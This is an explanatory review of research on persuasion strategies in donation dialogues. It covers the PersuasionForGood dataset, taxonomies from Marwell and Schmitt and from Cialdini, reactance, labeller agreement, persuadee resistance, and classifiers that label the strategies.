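# Persuasion strategies in dialogue: classifying them, generating them, and asking for donations

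## What persuasion strategies are and how a donation dialogue works

A persuasion strategy is a recognisable way of trying to change someone's mind or behaviour, such as citing evidence or evoking guilt. Psychologists and communication scholars have drawn up lists of these strategies since the 1960s. Computer scientists now use the lists to label what people say in conversation, train programs to recognise each strategy, and build chatbots that use the strategies. In their standard test, one participant in a text chat (the persuader) asks the other (the persuadee) to donate a small amount of real money to a children's charity. Researchers have not settled whether the persuader's choice of strategy matters.

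An invented example illustrates the labels. A research team pays two strangers, Maya and Tom, to chat online, and asks Maya to seek a donation. She first asks Tom whether he knows Save the Children (*source-related inquiry*, a question about the organisation behind the request). Tom has seen its adverts. Maya writes that it is a hundred years old and publishes its accounts (*credibility appeal*). She adds that children are sleeping in bus stations tonight because their homes are gone (*emotion appeal*), and that a dollar buys several packets of rehydration salts (*logical appeal*). Tom asks whether she is giving anything herself, and she says she is giving half of her bonus (*self-modelling*, or setting an example). She explains that the money comes out of his pay and that he chooses the amount (*donation information*), then asks for ten cents. When Tom agrees, she asks whether he could make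 it thirty (*foot-in-the-door*, following a small request with a larger one).

These names come from *Persuasion for Good* by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), who also collected the human conversations that most later studies reuse. They divide ten strategies into persuasive appeals, which are statements meant to move the persuadee towards the goal, and persuasive inquiries, which are questions that build rapport or help the persuader fit later appeals to the person. They count payment instructions as an appeal, reasoning that clear guidance makes people feel able to act and so more likely to do it. In this scheme, Maya's bare request for ten cents and Tom's yes are only dialogue acts, not strategies. A dialogue act is the function an utterance performs, such as greeting, asking for information or agreeing to donate.

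### Labelling and generation

Research on these conversations splits into two tasks, labelling and generation. Labelling takes a text and outputs the name of a strategy. Generation takes the conversation so far and the name of a strategy, and outputs a reply that uses that strategy. A complete chatbot also needs a strategy planner to choose the next strategy.

The label a message gets depends on whether researchers label sentences or whole turns, and on which list of strategies they use. Wang and colleagues label each sentence separately, because about half of the turns in their chats held more than two sentences with different purposes. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) gives each whole turn one label. Wang and colleagues use "I will match your donation" as an example of self-modelling, while Petrova and colleagues use an almost identical line to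 illustrate reciprocity, the pull to give something back. Both readings are sensible, since the offer sets an example and also proposes an exchange. A finding about "reciprocity" in one study may therefore concern the same sentences as a finding about "self-modelling" in another.

### Where the lists come from

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published the most detailed of the early lists in 1967. It has 16 techniques for gaining compliance, which Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, sets out with their definitions. Ten of them form pairs, one pleasant and one unpleasant:

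- promise and threat, where the persuader offers a reward or a punishment;
- positive and negative expertise, where the reward or punishment follows from the nature of things;
- positive and negative self-feeling, where the persuadee will feel better or worse about themselves;
- positive and negative altercasting, where a good person would comply or only a bad one would refuse;
- positive and negative esteem, where people the persuadee values will think better or worse of them.

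The other six are liking (being friendly first), pre-giving (a reward before the request), debt (calling in past favours), moral appeal, altruism ("do it for me") and aversive stimulation (punishing the person until they give in). Many people would call some of these manipulation or coercion.

Marwell and Schmitt wrote one message per technique for each of four imagined situations and asked 608 undergraduates which of the 64 messages they would use. Nobody in the study tried to persuade anyone, so the list shows what people are willing to say but gives no evidence about what works. The techniques also overlap. Boster points out that a father who tells his son "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math" is using positive esteem, but the line could also pass as positive expertise. When Boster reanalysed the answers, he found that they fitted a single scale. People seemed to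 guess how each message would make the listener feel and to reject any that fell below a personal ethical threshold. Three later studies applied the list to 11 new situations and found a suitable message for every technique each time, so its coverage is good despite the overlap.

In his 1984 book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini instead studied how salespeople, fundraisers and other professionals get people to say yes. He explained their success by a few shortcuts that people use when they lack the time to think everything through. His six principles are reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof (doing what others do), authority, liking and scarcity. Later research supports several of them fairly well. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, review evidence that people comply more with requesters they like, and that even a shared name or birthday can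 increase compliance. Petrova and colleagues built their own scheme from Cialdini's principles and the Marwell and Schmitt list. They started with 45 candidate strategies and merged those that could not be told apart in a pilot, which left 41.

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, tested the foot-in-the-door strategy, which makes a small request before a large one. They telephoned women in California with a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked to send five or six men to go through the cupboards for two hours. Women who had answered the earlier questions were more than twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request. The usual explanation is self-perception, meaning that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful and act accordingly.

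This may not carry over well to a chat. Cialdini and Goldstein report that the technique tends to backfire when the same person makes both requests with little or no delay, presumably because it is the requester's turn to give something. Maya is in that position. The opposite tactic, door-in-the-face, should suit her better. She would ask for an outrageous sum, accept Tom's refusal, and then ask for a modest one, so that Tom feels he owes her a concession in return. This tactic works best for good causes, and it fails if a different person makes the second request. The ten-strategy scheme has no label for it.

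The scheme's foot-in-the-door label is looser than the psychologists' term. Wang and colleagues define it as a small request followed by a larger one, but a label on one sentence cannot easily capture a sequence of requests. The labelled sentences include remarks that even a small gift means a lot, with no second request.

Cialdini and Goldstein also describe experiments by Dolinski and colleagues in which people complied with a request more often after a short, trivial dialogue than after a one-sided greeting. If conversation itself makes people more likely to comply, a donation at the end of a chat is weak evidence that any particular strategy used in it worked.

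### Two routes to a changed mind

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, is a theory of when arguments matter. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People who are both motivated and able to do this take the central route, where the quality of the arguments decides the outcome. Otherwise, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as how trustworthy the source seems. According to Simply Psychology's teaching guide *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, attitudes that change by the central route last longer and predict behaviour better. Wang and colleagues use the theory to argue for personalised persuasion, because a message that connects with how someone already sees the world gives that person a reason to think about it.

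A core prediction of the theory is that strong arguments beat weak ones by a wider margin among people who enjoy thinking. Although the theory is well known, the evidence for this prediction is limited. In a large replication project with 2,365 participants, strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones, but the margin did not reliably depend on how much the reader enjoyed thinking, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a later attempt with an improved design and 1,219 people across nine sites. It found the predicted pattern, but the effect was much smaller than in the study it repeated. This theory alone is not a good reason to expect large gains from matching arguments to people.

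### Reactance

Persuasion can also backfire. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel their freedom of choice is threatened experience reactance, an unpleasant arousal that drives them to regain that freedom. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, describe it as a mixture of anger and counterarguing. It grows with the size of the threat and how much the person cares about the freedom. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, note that people can feel reactance even when the advice is in their own interest, and that it sometimes produces a boomerang effect, where people do the opposite of what they were urged to do.

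Steindl and colleagues describe a study of fitness-club members in which "you have to do it" aroused more reactance than "consider it" and convinced fewer people. A closing reminder that the reader is free to decide can soften the effect. The average effects are modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, reports a correlation of 0.20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance, which is about 4% of the variation between people. Anger and negative thoughts correlate negatively with persuasion, at −0.23 and −0.18.

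Research on guilt appeals bears directly on donation chatbots. Steindl and colleagues cite an experiment in which guilt led directly to anger, but led to negative thoughts only by making people aware that they were reading a guilt appeal. This agrees with Fransen and colleagues' broader point that spotting a tactic can itself be a reason to resist it. Petrova and colleagues use reactance to interpret guilt lines such as "Don't you want to help stop that?", though they did not measure it.

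The second strand concerns the messenger. Roubroeks and colleagues, whose work Steindl and colleagues summarise, gave people advice on saving energy as plain text, as text with a picture of a robot, or as text with a film clip of the robot. The more social the robot seemed, the more threat and reactance people reported. This suggests that making chatbots more lifelike, as designers often try to do, could increase reactance when the bot is pushy. But the study used one-way advice about energy, so the result may not apply to a friendly conversation about charity.

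### Why donations became the test case

Wang and colleagues separate persuasion from negotiation by its goal. Negotiators look for an agreement that both sides accept, as when two people haggle over a used bicycle, while a persuader tries to change one particular person's attitude or decision.

A donation chat isn't quite a debate either, because Tom might agree with everything Maya writes and still keep his money. By contrast, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) follows a tradition in argumentation theory that treats persuasion dialogue as settling a conflict of opinion, and it uses a computer program to determine who won on logical grounds.

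An attitude outcome is what people say they think after a conversation, such as how highly they rate the charity, while a behaviour outcome is what they do. Either can change without the other. For example, a smoker may accept everything the doctor says and go on smoking, and a driver who loves speed slows down for a police car. Researchers on compliance have often asked people what they would do, which is easier than observing what they do. In the donation task, the persuadee privately types in an amount after the chat, up to the whole of the task payment. Researchers can compare this amount with what the persuadee said during the conversation, where a "yes, of course" may only have been polite.

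The donation task also involves tiny sums (in one published chat, the two strangers agree to give 30 cents each), so a team can run it hundreds of times at little cost and with little risk to anyone. And since hardly anybody objects to helping children, a refusal probably has little to do with the persuadee's politics.

These conveniences limit what we can conclude from the results. Someone deciding about 30 cents has little reason to think hard, so on Petty and Cacioppo's account, surface cues should work better than good arguments. Because the cause is popular, some persuadees would also give without any persuasion. Strategies may matter more, or work differently, when the request is large or the cause divides people.

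### Agreement beyond chance

All research on strategies depends on labels, so it matters whether two labellers would give the same ones. The plain percentage of matches is misleading, because labellers who guess will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

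Suppose two people read 100 sentences and mark each as an emotion appeal or not. Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 60, so A is 0.80. They disagree on the other 20, with each person saying yes to ten of them. Each says yes 30% of the time. At those rates, they would both say yes by chance 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time and both say no 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time. E is the sum, 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which counts as "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale.

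The correction matters most for rare strategies. If two labellers each mark five of 100 sentences but never the same one, they still agree on the other 90, but kappa is slightly below zero.

Real labels show the same gap. Petrova and colleagues had three language models label the same turns. When the models only had to decide whether a turn was persuasion or conversation management, pairs of models agreed 84–88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66–0.75. When they labeled turns using the full list of strategies, kappa fell to 0.38–0.54.

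Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but can handle more than two labellers and missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues' four coders reached an alpha above 0.70 for every category during practice rounds. High agreement does not make a label right. Coders could all label "every little helps" as foot-in-the-door, for example, and a psychologist would still object because that technique requires a second request.

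People agree much less when they judge how persuasive a text is than when they name its strategy. Robinson and colleagues asked seven crowdworkers at a time which of two debate excerpts had the more persuasive speaker, and alpha was only 0.188. Part of the difference must come from training, since Wang and colleagues' coders had discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme together. But Robinson and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to the task, because readers bring their own beliefs and standards to judgments of persuasiveness.

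## Human conversations labelled by strategy

Most research on donation dialogues draws on one collection of chats, PersuasionForGood. Wang and colleagues gathered its 1,017 conversations over two months on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose Save the Children as the charity because it is one of the best known in the world.

### Collecting the chats

Before chatting, both participants answered 62 questions from four psychological questionnaires. Twenty-five questions covered the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extroversion and agreeableness, and 23 covered moral foundations, meaning how much weight a person gives to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Ten asked about values such as benevolence and tradition, and the last four asked whether the person decides by reasoning or by intuition. The researchers wanted these profiles because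 they hoped to build a chatbot that picks strategies to suit the individual.

They then assigned the two roles at random. The persuader received tips on different strategies, with example sentences. The persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns, and the researchers encouraged pairs to continue until they reached an agreement. Afterwards, both entered their donations privately.

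Because roles were assigned at random, a persuader's habits should have no systematic connection with the persuadee's personality. But persuaders could adapt once the chat began. If they switched tactics when they sensed reluctance, the new tactic and the reluctance will appear together in the data, whatever effect the tactic had.

Persuadees donated in 545 of the chats (54%) and persuaders in 424 (42%). Every persuadee talked with a persuader, so the data don't show how many would have donated after a plain request.

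The data on how much people donated are less reliable than the data on whether they donated. Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35. Petrova and colleagues count the same 545 donors in the released data but report an average of $2.17. In one chat, a persuader says the limit is two dollars, and an average that includes people who gave nothing can hardly exceed that. The released file probably contains some amounts that people typed but could not have paid.

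Another weakness is that 1,285 people filled the 2,034 places, so many took part more than once. A returning persuadee knew what to expect and may have read the persuader's tips in an earlier session. Petrova and colleagues point out that the released data has no worker identifiers, so later researchers can't check how much this matters.

### The ten labels

Wang and colleagues based their labels on theories of persuasion and a first look at ten random conversations. The four coders reached an alpha above 0.70 in two practice rounds on five more. Each coder then worked alone, so most of the 300 labelled conversations were labelled by only one person.

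The table lists the ten strategies and the number of persuader sentences labelled with each. The first seven are appeals and the last three are inquiries.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence, for instance that a gift makes a tangible difference | "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today." | 325 |
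| Emotion appeal | Tells an involving story, or stirs empathy, anger or guilt | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials and achievements, usually from an objective source | "And the charity is highly rated with many positive rewards." | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request to prepare for a larger one | "And sometimes even a small help is a lot" | 134 |
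| Self-modelling | Announces an intention to donate, as an example to follow | "I will donate to Save the Children myself." | 150 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving, or a good outcome for someone who received help | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." | 91 |
| Donation information | Explains the procedure or the range of amounts | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." | 362 |
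| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Are you familiar with the organization?" | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for opinions and expectations about the task | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own experience of giving | "Have you donated to charity before?" | 151 |

The other 1,737 of the 4,313 sentences contain no strategy. They include greetings, thanks and the donation request itself. Wang and colleagues did not count the request as a strategy because every persuader has to make it, whatever the result.

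Three in ten of the sentences that use a strategy are credibility appeals, but there is less than one personal-story sentence for every three chats, so any conclusions about personal stories from this collection rest on very little text.

Some labels are also broad. One of the two examples Wang and colleagues give for the logical appeal is telling someone they should feel proud, which looks more like flattery than logic. Their emotion appeal combines guilt, anger and empathy, which Petrova and colleagues' longer list separates. Persuaders who appealed to emotion mostly described sad facts, and their sentences averaged 0.22 for negative feeling and 0.10 for positive on an automatic word-scoring tool. Logical appeals used more positive words than negative ones because they described what a donation achieves.

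Persuaders also used the strategies at different points in the conversation. They mostly asked whether the other person knew the charity in the first three turns, and credibility appeals were also most common near the start. Logical and emotion appeals were most common in the middle, and donation information came late. Personal stories, self-modelling and foot-in-the-door were spread more evenly. A label therefore partly reflects how far the conversation has progressed. For example, someone who hears how the payment works may already have decided to give.

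### One labelled conversation

Wang and colleagues print one conversation with all its labels, many of which could have been different.

The persuader begins by asking whether the persuadee is interested in protecting children's rights. This is labelled a source-related inquiry, although it does not mention the charity and could equally be labelled a question about the persuadee's opinions. The persuader then introduces Save the Children and calls donations essential to children's health, education and safety. This is labelled a credibility appeal, but it also gives a reason to donate, as a logical appeal does.

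The persuadee asks whether this is the group where people used to "sponsor" a child. The persuader sends a link to the website, then says that 1,000 children were killed or injured in Syria in the first two months of 2018. This sentence is labelled an emotion appeal. The fact is horrifying, but it is also a statistic with a date, so another coder could have called it evidence. A little later the persuader explains that sponsors choose the location, and this practical detail is labelled another credibility appeal.

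When the persuadee asks about a connection with the charity, the persuader says there is none, but promises to donate some of the payment (self-modelling) and explains that the research team will pass the money on (donation information). The persuader then uses a single sentence to call their own gift too small and ask the persuadee to add something. That sentence is labelled a proposal to donate, so it is not included in the strategy counts, even though half of it is the persuader setting an example.

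The persuadee offers to match the persuader's gift. The persuader replies that if the persuadee gives the full 30 cents, "i will have no moral right to donate less". This reply is also labelled self-modelling, but it reads more like a bargain, because a self-modelling persuader by definition goes first and this one is promising to follow.

The persuader and persuadee agree to donate 30 cents each. By then the persuadee has mentioned that she and her husband run a small aid organisation in the Philippines. She probably needed little persuading, but a researcher who looked only at the persuader's labels would miss this.

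Wang and colleagues accept that one sentence can fit several strategies, and had their classifier predict only the most salient one. Their example is "Even five cents can help save children's life", which makes a small request sound easy and also claims a concrete benefit. A different set of coders could well produce different counts for neighbouring strategies, such as logical and emotion appeals, but the split between appeals and questions would probably change less.

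### Amateurs with a tip sheet

The persuaders were ordinary online workers, and many of them were not very good at persuading. In one of the chats copied to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, the pair discuss the weather and an approaching storm for seven turns before the persuader writes, "I guess I should get into what this chat is supposed to be about." In another, the persuader talks a sceptical persuadee into giving a penny and offers to give five cents. The two then chat about the weather again, probably to reach the required ten turns.

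A third persuader names the wrong charity. The persuadee points this out, then asks how many countries Save the Children works in and whether any big company supports it. The persuader says they know of none. The persuadee promises to donate anyway, adding that IKEA and Disney work with the charity. An analyst could count this chat as a successful persuasion, although the persuadee knew more about the charity than the persuader.

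How often a strategy appears depends on the tips persuaders had just read, and perhaps on how easy it was to copy facts from the charity's website. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how people persuade without coaching. Wang and colleagues also checked their scheme against chats written by people who had read those tips, so it isn't surprising that the labels fit.

Professional fundraisers, who know their cause and have practised their pitch, may talk quite differently. The harsher techniques on Marwell and Schmitt's list barely occur. Petrova and colleagues found threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity in only 0.2% of persuader turns, so the collection gives no useful evidence about whether such tactics would work.

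The chats are a good record of how the two sides respond to each other. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, used the 300 labelled conversations to measure how much each person's words shape what the other writes. They had a language model predict a person's next message with and without the partner's earlier messages masked, then calculated how much seeing those messages improved the prediction. The persuader's messages improved predictions of the persuadee's by an average of 1.70 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). In the other direction, the gain was only 0.05 bits. Persuaders had the larger influence in 98% of the conversations.

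One plausible reason is that persuadees spend much of the chat answering questions, while persuaders work through points they had planned to make. Persuaders influenced the next reply less when they used personal stories, credibility appeals, foot-in-the-door or donation information. Goodall and colleagues suggest that such content is self-contained and gives few clues to what the persuadee will write next. They caution that these strategies may still be effective, since people can be moved by a story without echoing it.

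### Labels for written requests

Other researchers have labelled requests that people wrote without a tip sheet and posted online for their own purposes. The posts are one-sided, so the lists of strategies do not include inquiries.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Let’s Make Your Request More Persuasive*, studied messages on Kiva, a lending website where members of a team urge each other to lend to a particular borrower. They used six labels:

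- scarcity, such as a loan that is about to expire;
- emotion, such as a description of a miserable situation;
- commitment, where the writer mentions having already lent;
- social identity, an appeal to the team or its shared interests;
- concreteness, meaning specific facts;
- impact and value, meaning what the loan will achieve.

They also considered reciprocity and authority, but found too few cases. The difference between two labels can be very small. In their example of concreteness, a borrower "is 51% raised and needs $825". Their example of scarcity has the same figures and adds "in 3 days".

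Yang and colleagues sampled 200 messages of each length from one to six sentences, or 4,200 sentences in total. Two Mechanical Turk workers labelled each sentence, with moderate agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.524, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then discarded every sentence on which the two disagreed, about three in ten, leaving 2,898. This gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the ambiguous sentences that a program would meet in real use.

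In *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, Chen and Yang (2021) merged earlier lists into eight strategies meant to apply in any setting. They used requests from Kiva and from two Reddit forums, one where people ask strangers for a free pizza and one where they ask for loans with interest. Commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity are meant to work as mental shortcuts, while credibility, evidence and impact are meant to make readers weigh the request on its merits. Placing credibility in the second group is debatable, because the elaboration likelihood model treats the trustworthiness of a source as a typical shortcut.

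Chen and Yang match their labels to the charity ones where they can, pairing commitment with self-modelling and impact with logical appeal. The two schemes differ elsewhere. Chen and Yang give "Your help is deeply appreciated!" as an example of politeness, whereas Wang and colleagues don't count thanking the persuadee as a strategy. Reciprocity in the loan forum includes a promise to pay 5% interest, which is closer to a contract than to returning a favour.

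Four research assistants labelled the same 400 sentences to test the scheme, and average kappa ranged from 0.54 on Kiva to 0.62 in the loan forum. No site had enough examples of all eight strategies, so Chen and Yang merged the rare ones into an "other" category, which left five or six per site. Only evidence, impact and politeness remained separate on all three sites. Emotion was too rare in the loan forum, as was credibility among the pizza requests. The strategies people use seem to depend a good deal on what they are asking for, so results from a charity chat may not apply in other settings.

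### How persuadees resist

Wang and colleagues' scheme for persuadees has one general label for negative reactions to a donation and another for declining. Two teams later sorted the objections in these chats more finely, both using Fransen and colleagues' four broad kinds of resistance: avoiding the message, contesting it, processing it in a biased way, and asserting oneself.

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding User Resistance Strategies in Persuasive Conversations*, found 447 resisting utterances in 166 of the 1,017 chats. Their two trained annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.806. Nearly all the utterances fell under four labels:

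- avoidance, such as "Let's leave it at that" (127);
- weighting attributes, or dwelling on whatever supports a refusal, as when one persuadee wondered if donations would buy an executive another yacht (116);
- self-assertion, such as "I can't afford much" (114);
- contesting the content of what the persuader wrote (84).

Only one persuadee objected openly to the persuader's tactics: "Pushiness does not make for a good salesperson." Psychologists have good evidence that people resist when they spot a tactic, but the persuadees in these chats almost never mentioned one.

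In *RESPER*, Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021) labelled 530 of the chats using a set of seven strategies. Four of the researchers did the labelling, after reaching an agreement (kappa) of 0.787 on practice chats.

| Resisting strategy | Example | Share of persuadee utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Information inquiry | "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | 7.19% |
| Personal choice | "I prefer to volunteer my time" | 2.52% |
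| Counter-argument | "There are other people who are richer" | 2.28% |
| Source derogation | "My money probably won't go to the right place" | 2.16% |
| Hesitance | "I might have to wait until my check arrives" | 1.76% |
| Self-pity | "I have my own children" | 1.58% |
| Self-assertion | "Not today" | 0.94% |

Tian and colleagues found no attacks on the charity, while Dutt and colleagues counted about one in every 46 utterances. The two teams probably put the same doubts in different categories, since the remark about the yacht would be a good example of source derogation. They also differ on self-assertion, which for Dutt and colleagues means a refusal with no reason given, so "I can't afford much" would probably go under self-pity.

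The most doubtful choice is to treat factual questions as resistance. Dutt and colleagues argue that a sceptic can use the answers as reasons to refuse, for example by asking where the money goes and then saying they would rather help children in their own country. They also found that persuadees who asked more questions were somewhat more likely to refuse. But interested people ask questions too, and the persuadee in Wang and colleagues' printed conversation asks several before giving the full 30 cents.

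Persuadees who openly resist donate less often. They donated in 22% of the chats where Tian and colleagues found resistance, compared with 54% of chats overall. The rate was 15% in chats with self-assertion and 26% in chats with weighting attributes. The team suggests that persuaders can answer a specific doubt more easily than a firm refusal. This is plausible, but with about 80 chats in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

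Dutt and colleagues trained a program to predict donations from the sequence of labels alone. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 with the persuadee's resistance labels, 0.59 with the persuader's strategies, and 0.65 with both. The small advantage of the resistance labels is unsurprising, because a reply like "Not today" is almost the outcome itself. We can infer little from it about whether the persuader could have done better.

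Tian and colleagues found resistance in the chats of only 129 of the 472 persuadees who donated nothing. The annotators recognised no objection from the other 343, and Wang and colleagues found that some persuadees agreed to donate and then didn't. A chatbot that adjusts its strategy only when it detects an objection would therefore miss most of the people who won't donate.

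## Automatic classifiers checked against human labels

Wang and colleagues labelled 300 of their 1,017 charity chats. A classifier, a program that assigns labels to text, could label the other 717. It could also track which strategies a chatbot has already used in a conversation. To test a classifier, researchers hide some of the human labels and check how many the program reproduces.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

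Accuracy, the share of sentences that a program labels correctly, is a poor measure here because some labels are much more common than others. Of the 4,313 labelled sentences, 1,737 contain no strategy, so a program that labelled every sentence "non-strategy" would be 40.3% accurate without recognising any strategies.

Macro-F1 corrects for this. It starts from two proportions for each label. Precision is the share of the program's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the label's true cases that the program finds. F1 combines them and is low if either one is low:

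F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program marks 60 sentences as personal stories and is right about 45 of them. Its precision is 45/60, or 0.75. The human coders found 91 personal stories, so its recall is 45/91, or 0.49, and its F1 is 0.60. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all 11 labels (the ten strategies plus "non-strategy"), so the 91 personal stories count as much as the 779 credibility appeals.

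The program that always answers "non-strategy" has a precision of 0.403 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.574. Its F1 is zero on the other ten labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.574 / 11, or 5.2%.

Wang and colleagues report nearly the same macro-F1, 5.21%, for a baseline they call "majority vote", but they give its accuracy as 18.1%, which is the share of credibility appeals (779 of 4,313). A program that always answered "credibility appeal" would have a macro-F1 of only 2.8%, so the two figures seem to come from different programs. The correct baseline accuracy is 40.3%. Their classifier still beats it, but by about 35 percentage points instead of 57.

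### The 2019 network

Wang and colleagues' classifier is now mainly of historical interest. It is a neural network of a type that was common before large language models, and it labels a sentence in six steps:

1. It converts each word into 300 numbers from a ready-made table, in which words with similar uses have similar numbers.
2. It runs the persuadee's previous message through an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and keeps a running summary. The final summary is the starting point for the next step.
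3. It runs the sentence itself through another LSTM in both directions, and joins each word's numbers to the running summary at that point. The same word can then count differently in different surroundings.
4. It keeps only the largest value in each position across all the words, which reduces a sentence of any length to one list of fixed length.
5. It adds ten numbers for the position of the turn in the conversation, three scores for positive, negative and neutral feeling, and 50 numbers for patterns in the characters. The character patterns come from a network that others had trained on 80 million Amazon reviews.
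6. It picks the most likely of the 11 labels from the combined list.

Wang and colleagues split the labelled data into five parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the parts and averaged the results. The full network reached an accuracy of 74.8% and a macro-F1 of 59.6%. Macro-F1 was lower because the network often misclassified the rarer strategies.

Nearly all of this performance came from the sentence itself. Without the extra information, the network reached 74.3% accuracy and 59.0% macro-F1. The extras together corrected about 22 of 4,313 sentences. Adding only the previous message raised accuracy by 0.1 points and macro-F1 by 0.3. Wang and colleagues tried three other ways of encoding that message, and all made the results worse. Adding only the sentiment scores gave a macro-F1 of 59.7%, slightly above the full network's. Differences this small are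 weak evidence that any of the extras helped.

Wang and colleagues suggest that context added little because the messages are too long and complex to summarise easily. Another likely reason is that many sentences don't need context. "Have you heard of Save the Children?" is a source-related inquiry wherever it appears. The network also had no access to the persuader's previous sentence, which is often the better clue. For example, when a persuader makes two credibility appeals in a row, the second can be hard to identify without the first.

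### Pretrained language models

Later teams took language models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on the labelled chats. *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (Chen, Ghosal and colleagues, 2020) used RoBERTa, an improved version of the early language model BERT. RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 63.3% on single sentences, almost four points above the 2019 network with all its extras.

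Context helped a little more this time. Adding the rest of the conversation raised macro-F1 to 64.1%, and tracking each speaker's messages separately as well raised it to 65.5%. Switching to a better language model still helped more.

Chen and colleagues expected a further improvement from a component that learns which labels tend to follow each other, but it didn't help. Some pairs are common, such as a question about the charity followed by a credibility appeal, but most are rare. The team concludes that the order of persuasion strategies probably isn't governed by strict rules, as the order of words in a sentence is. Three hundred chats may also be too few to reveal the weaker patterns.

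Saha, Kalra and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of BERT on Persuasion for Good*, found that ordinary training of BERT on the labels brought no significant gain. They then showed the model rare labels more often during training and arranged the labels in a hierarchy, so that the model could, for example, separate broad groups before choosing within them. Together these changes raised F1 by 10.79 points over the best earlier result. They say that result was achieved without a pretrained language model, which suggests it came from the 2019 network and would put the new score at about 70%. Much of the earlier weakness, then, came from having too few examples of some strategies.

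### Learning from unlabelled posts

Labelling sentences by hand is expensive, but with online requests it is often already known whether the writer got what they asked for. Chen and Yang used these outcomes as weak supervision to help train a classifier for their eight strategies. They had 15,700 labelled sentences and about 377,000 unlabelled ones from the lending site Kiva and the two Reddit forums.

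Their model assumes that each sentence s comes from a strategy y and some remaining content z:

p(s, z, y) = p(s | z, y) × p(z) × p(y)

The model estimates y and z for each sentence, then reconstructs the sentence from those estimates. Poor estimates produce poor reconstructions, so the model can learn even from unlabelled sentences. Another part combines the estimates for all the sentences in a post to predict whether the request succeeded. For labelled sentences, training also directly penalises predicting the wrong strategy.

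Chen and Yang's model helped most when labels were scarce. With 20 labelled pizza requests (99 sentences), combining it with BERT raised macro-F1 from 30.6% for BERT alone to 41.0%. With all 1,382 training sentences from that forum, the increase was from 54.0% to 58.3%. On the other two sites, the gain was about six points with 20 labelled posts and one or two points with the full set.

The outcomes of the requests helped very little in identifying strategies. When Chen and Yang added them to a version of the model without BERT, which learned only by rebuilding sentences, macro-F1 never rose by as much as one point. This is understandable, because the model was poor at predicting outcomes. It correctly predicted the outcome of 67.8% of the pizza requests, but roughly 70% of those requests fail, so always predicting failure would have worked about as well. If success depended heavily on strategy,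 the outcomes should have been more useful for identifying strategies.

### Language models as labellers

A large language model can label text from written definitions without training on labelled examples, which makes much longer lists of strategies practical. Petrova and colleagues labelled all 10,600 persuader turns in the charity chats this way, using 41 strategies in 11 categories plus nine labels for conversation management, such as greetings and closings. The table shows how their main model distributed the turns.

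| Category | Examples of strategies | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms, morality and values | Moral appeal, guilt induction | 1,331 | 12.6% |
| Rational and impact appeal | Rational appeal, logical appeal | 973 | 9.2% |
| Framing and presentation | Framing, loss aversion | 771 | 7.3% |
| Authority and expertise | Credibility appeal, expertise | 697 | 6.6% |
| Call to action | Call to action, liking | 646 | 6.1% |
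| Emotional influence | Empathy appeal, storytelling, fear appeal | 637 | 6.0% |
| Commitment and consistency | Foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face | 389 | 3.7% |
| Social influence | Social proof, unity | 247 | 2.3% |
| Exchange and incentives | Reciprocity, pre-giving, debt | 222 | 2.1% |
| Urgency and scarcity | Urgency, scarcity | 19 | 0.2% |
| Threat and pressure | Threat, aversive stimulation | 7 | 0.1% |
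| Conversation management | Greeting, acknowledgement | 4,661 | 44.0% |

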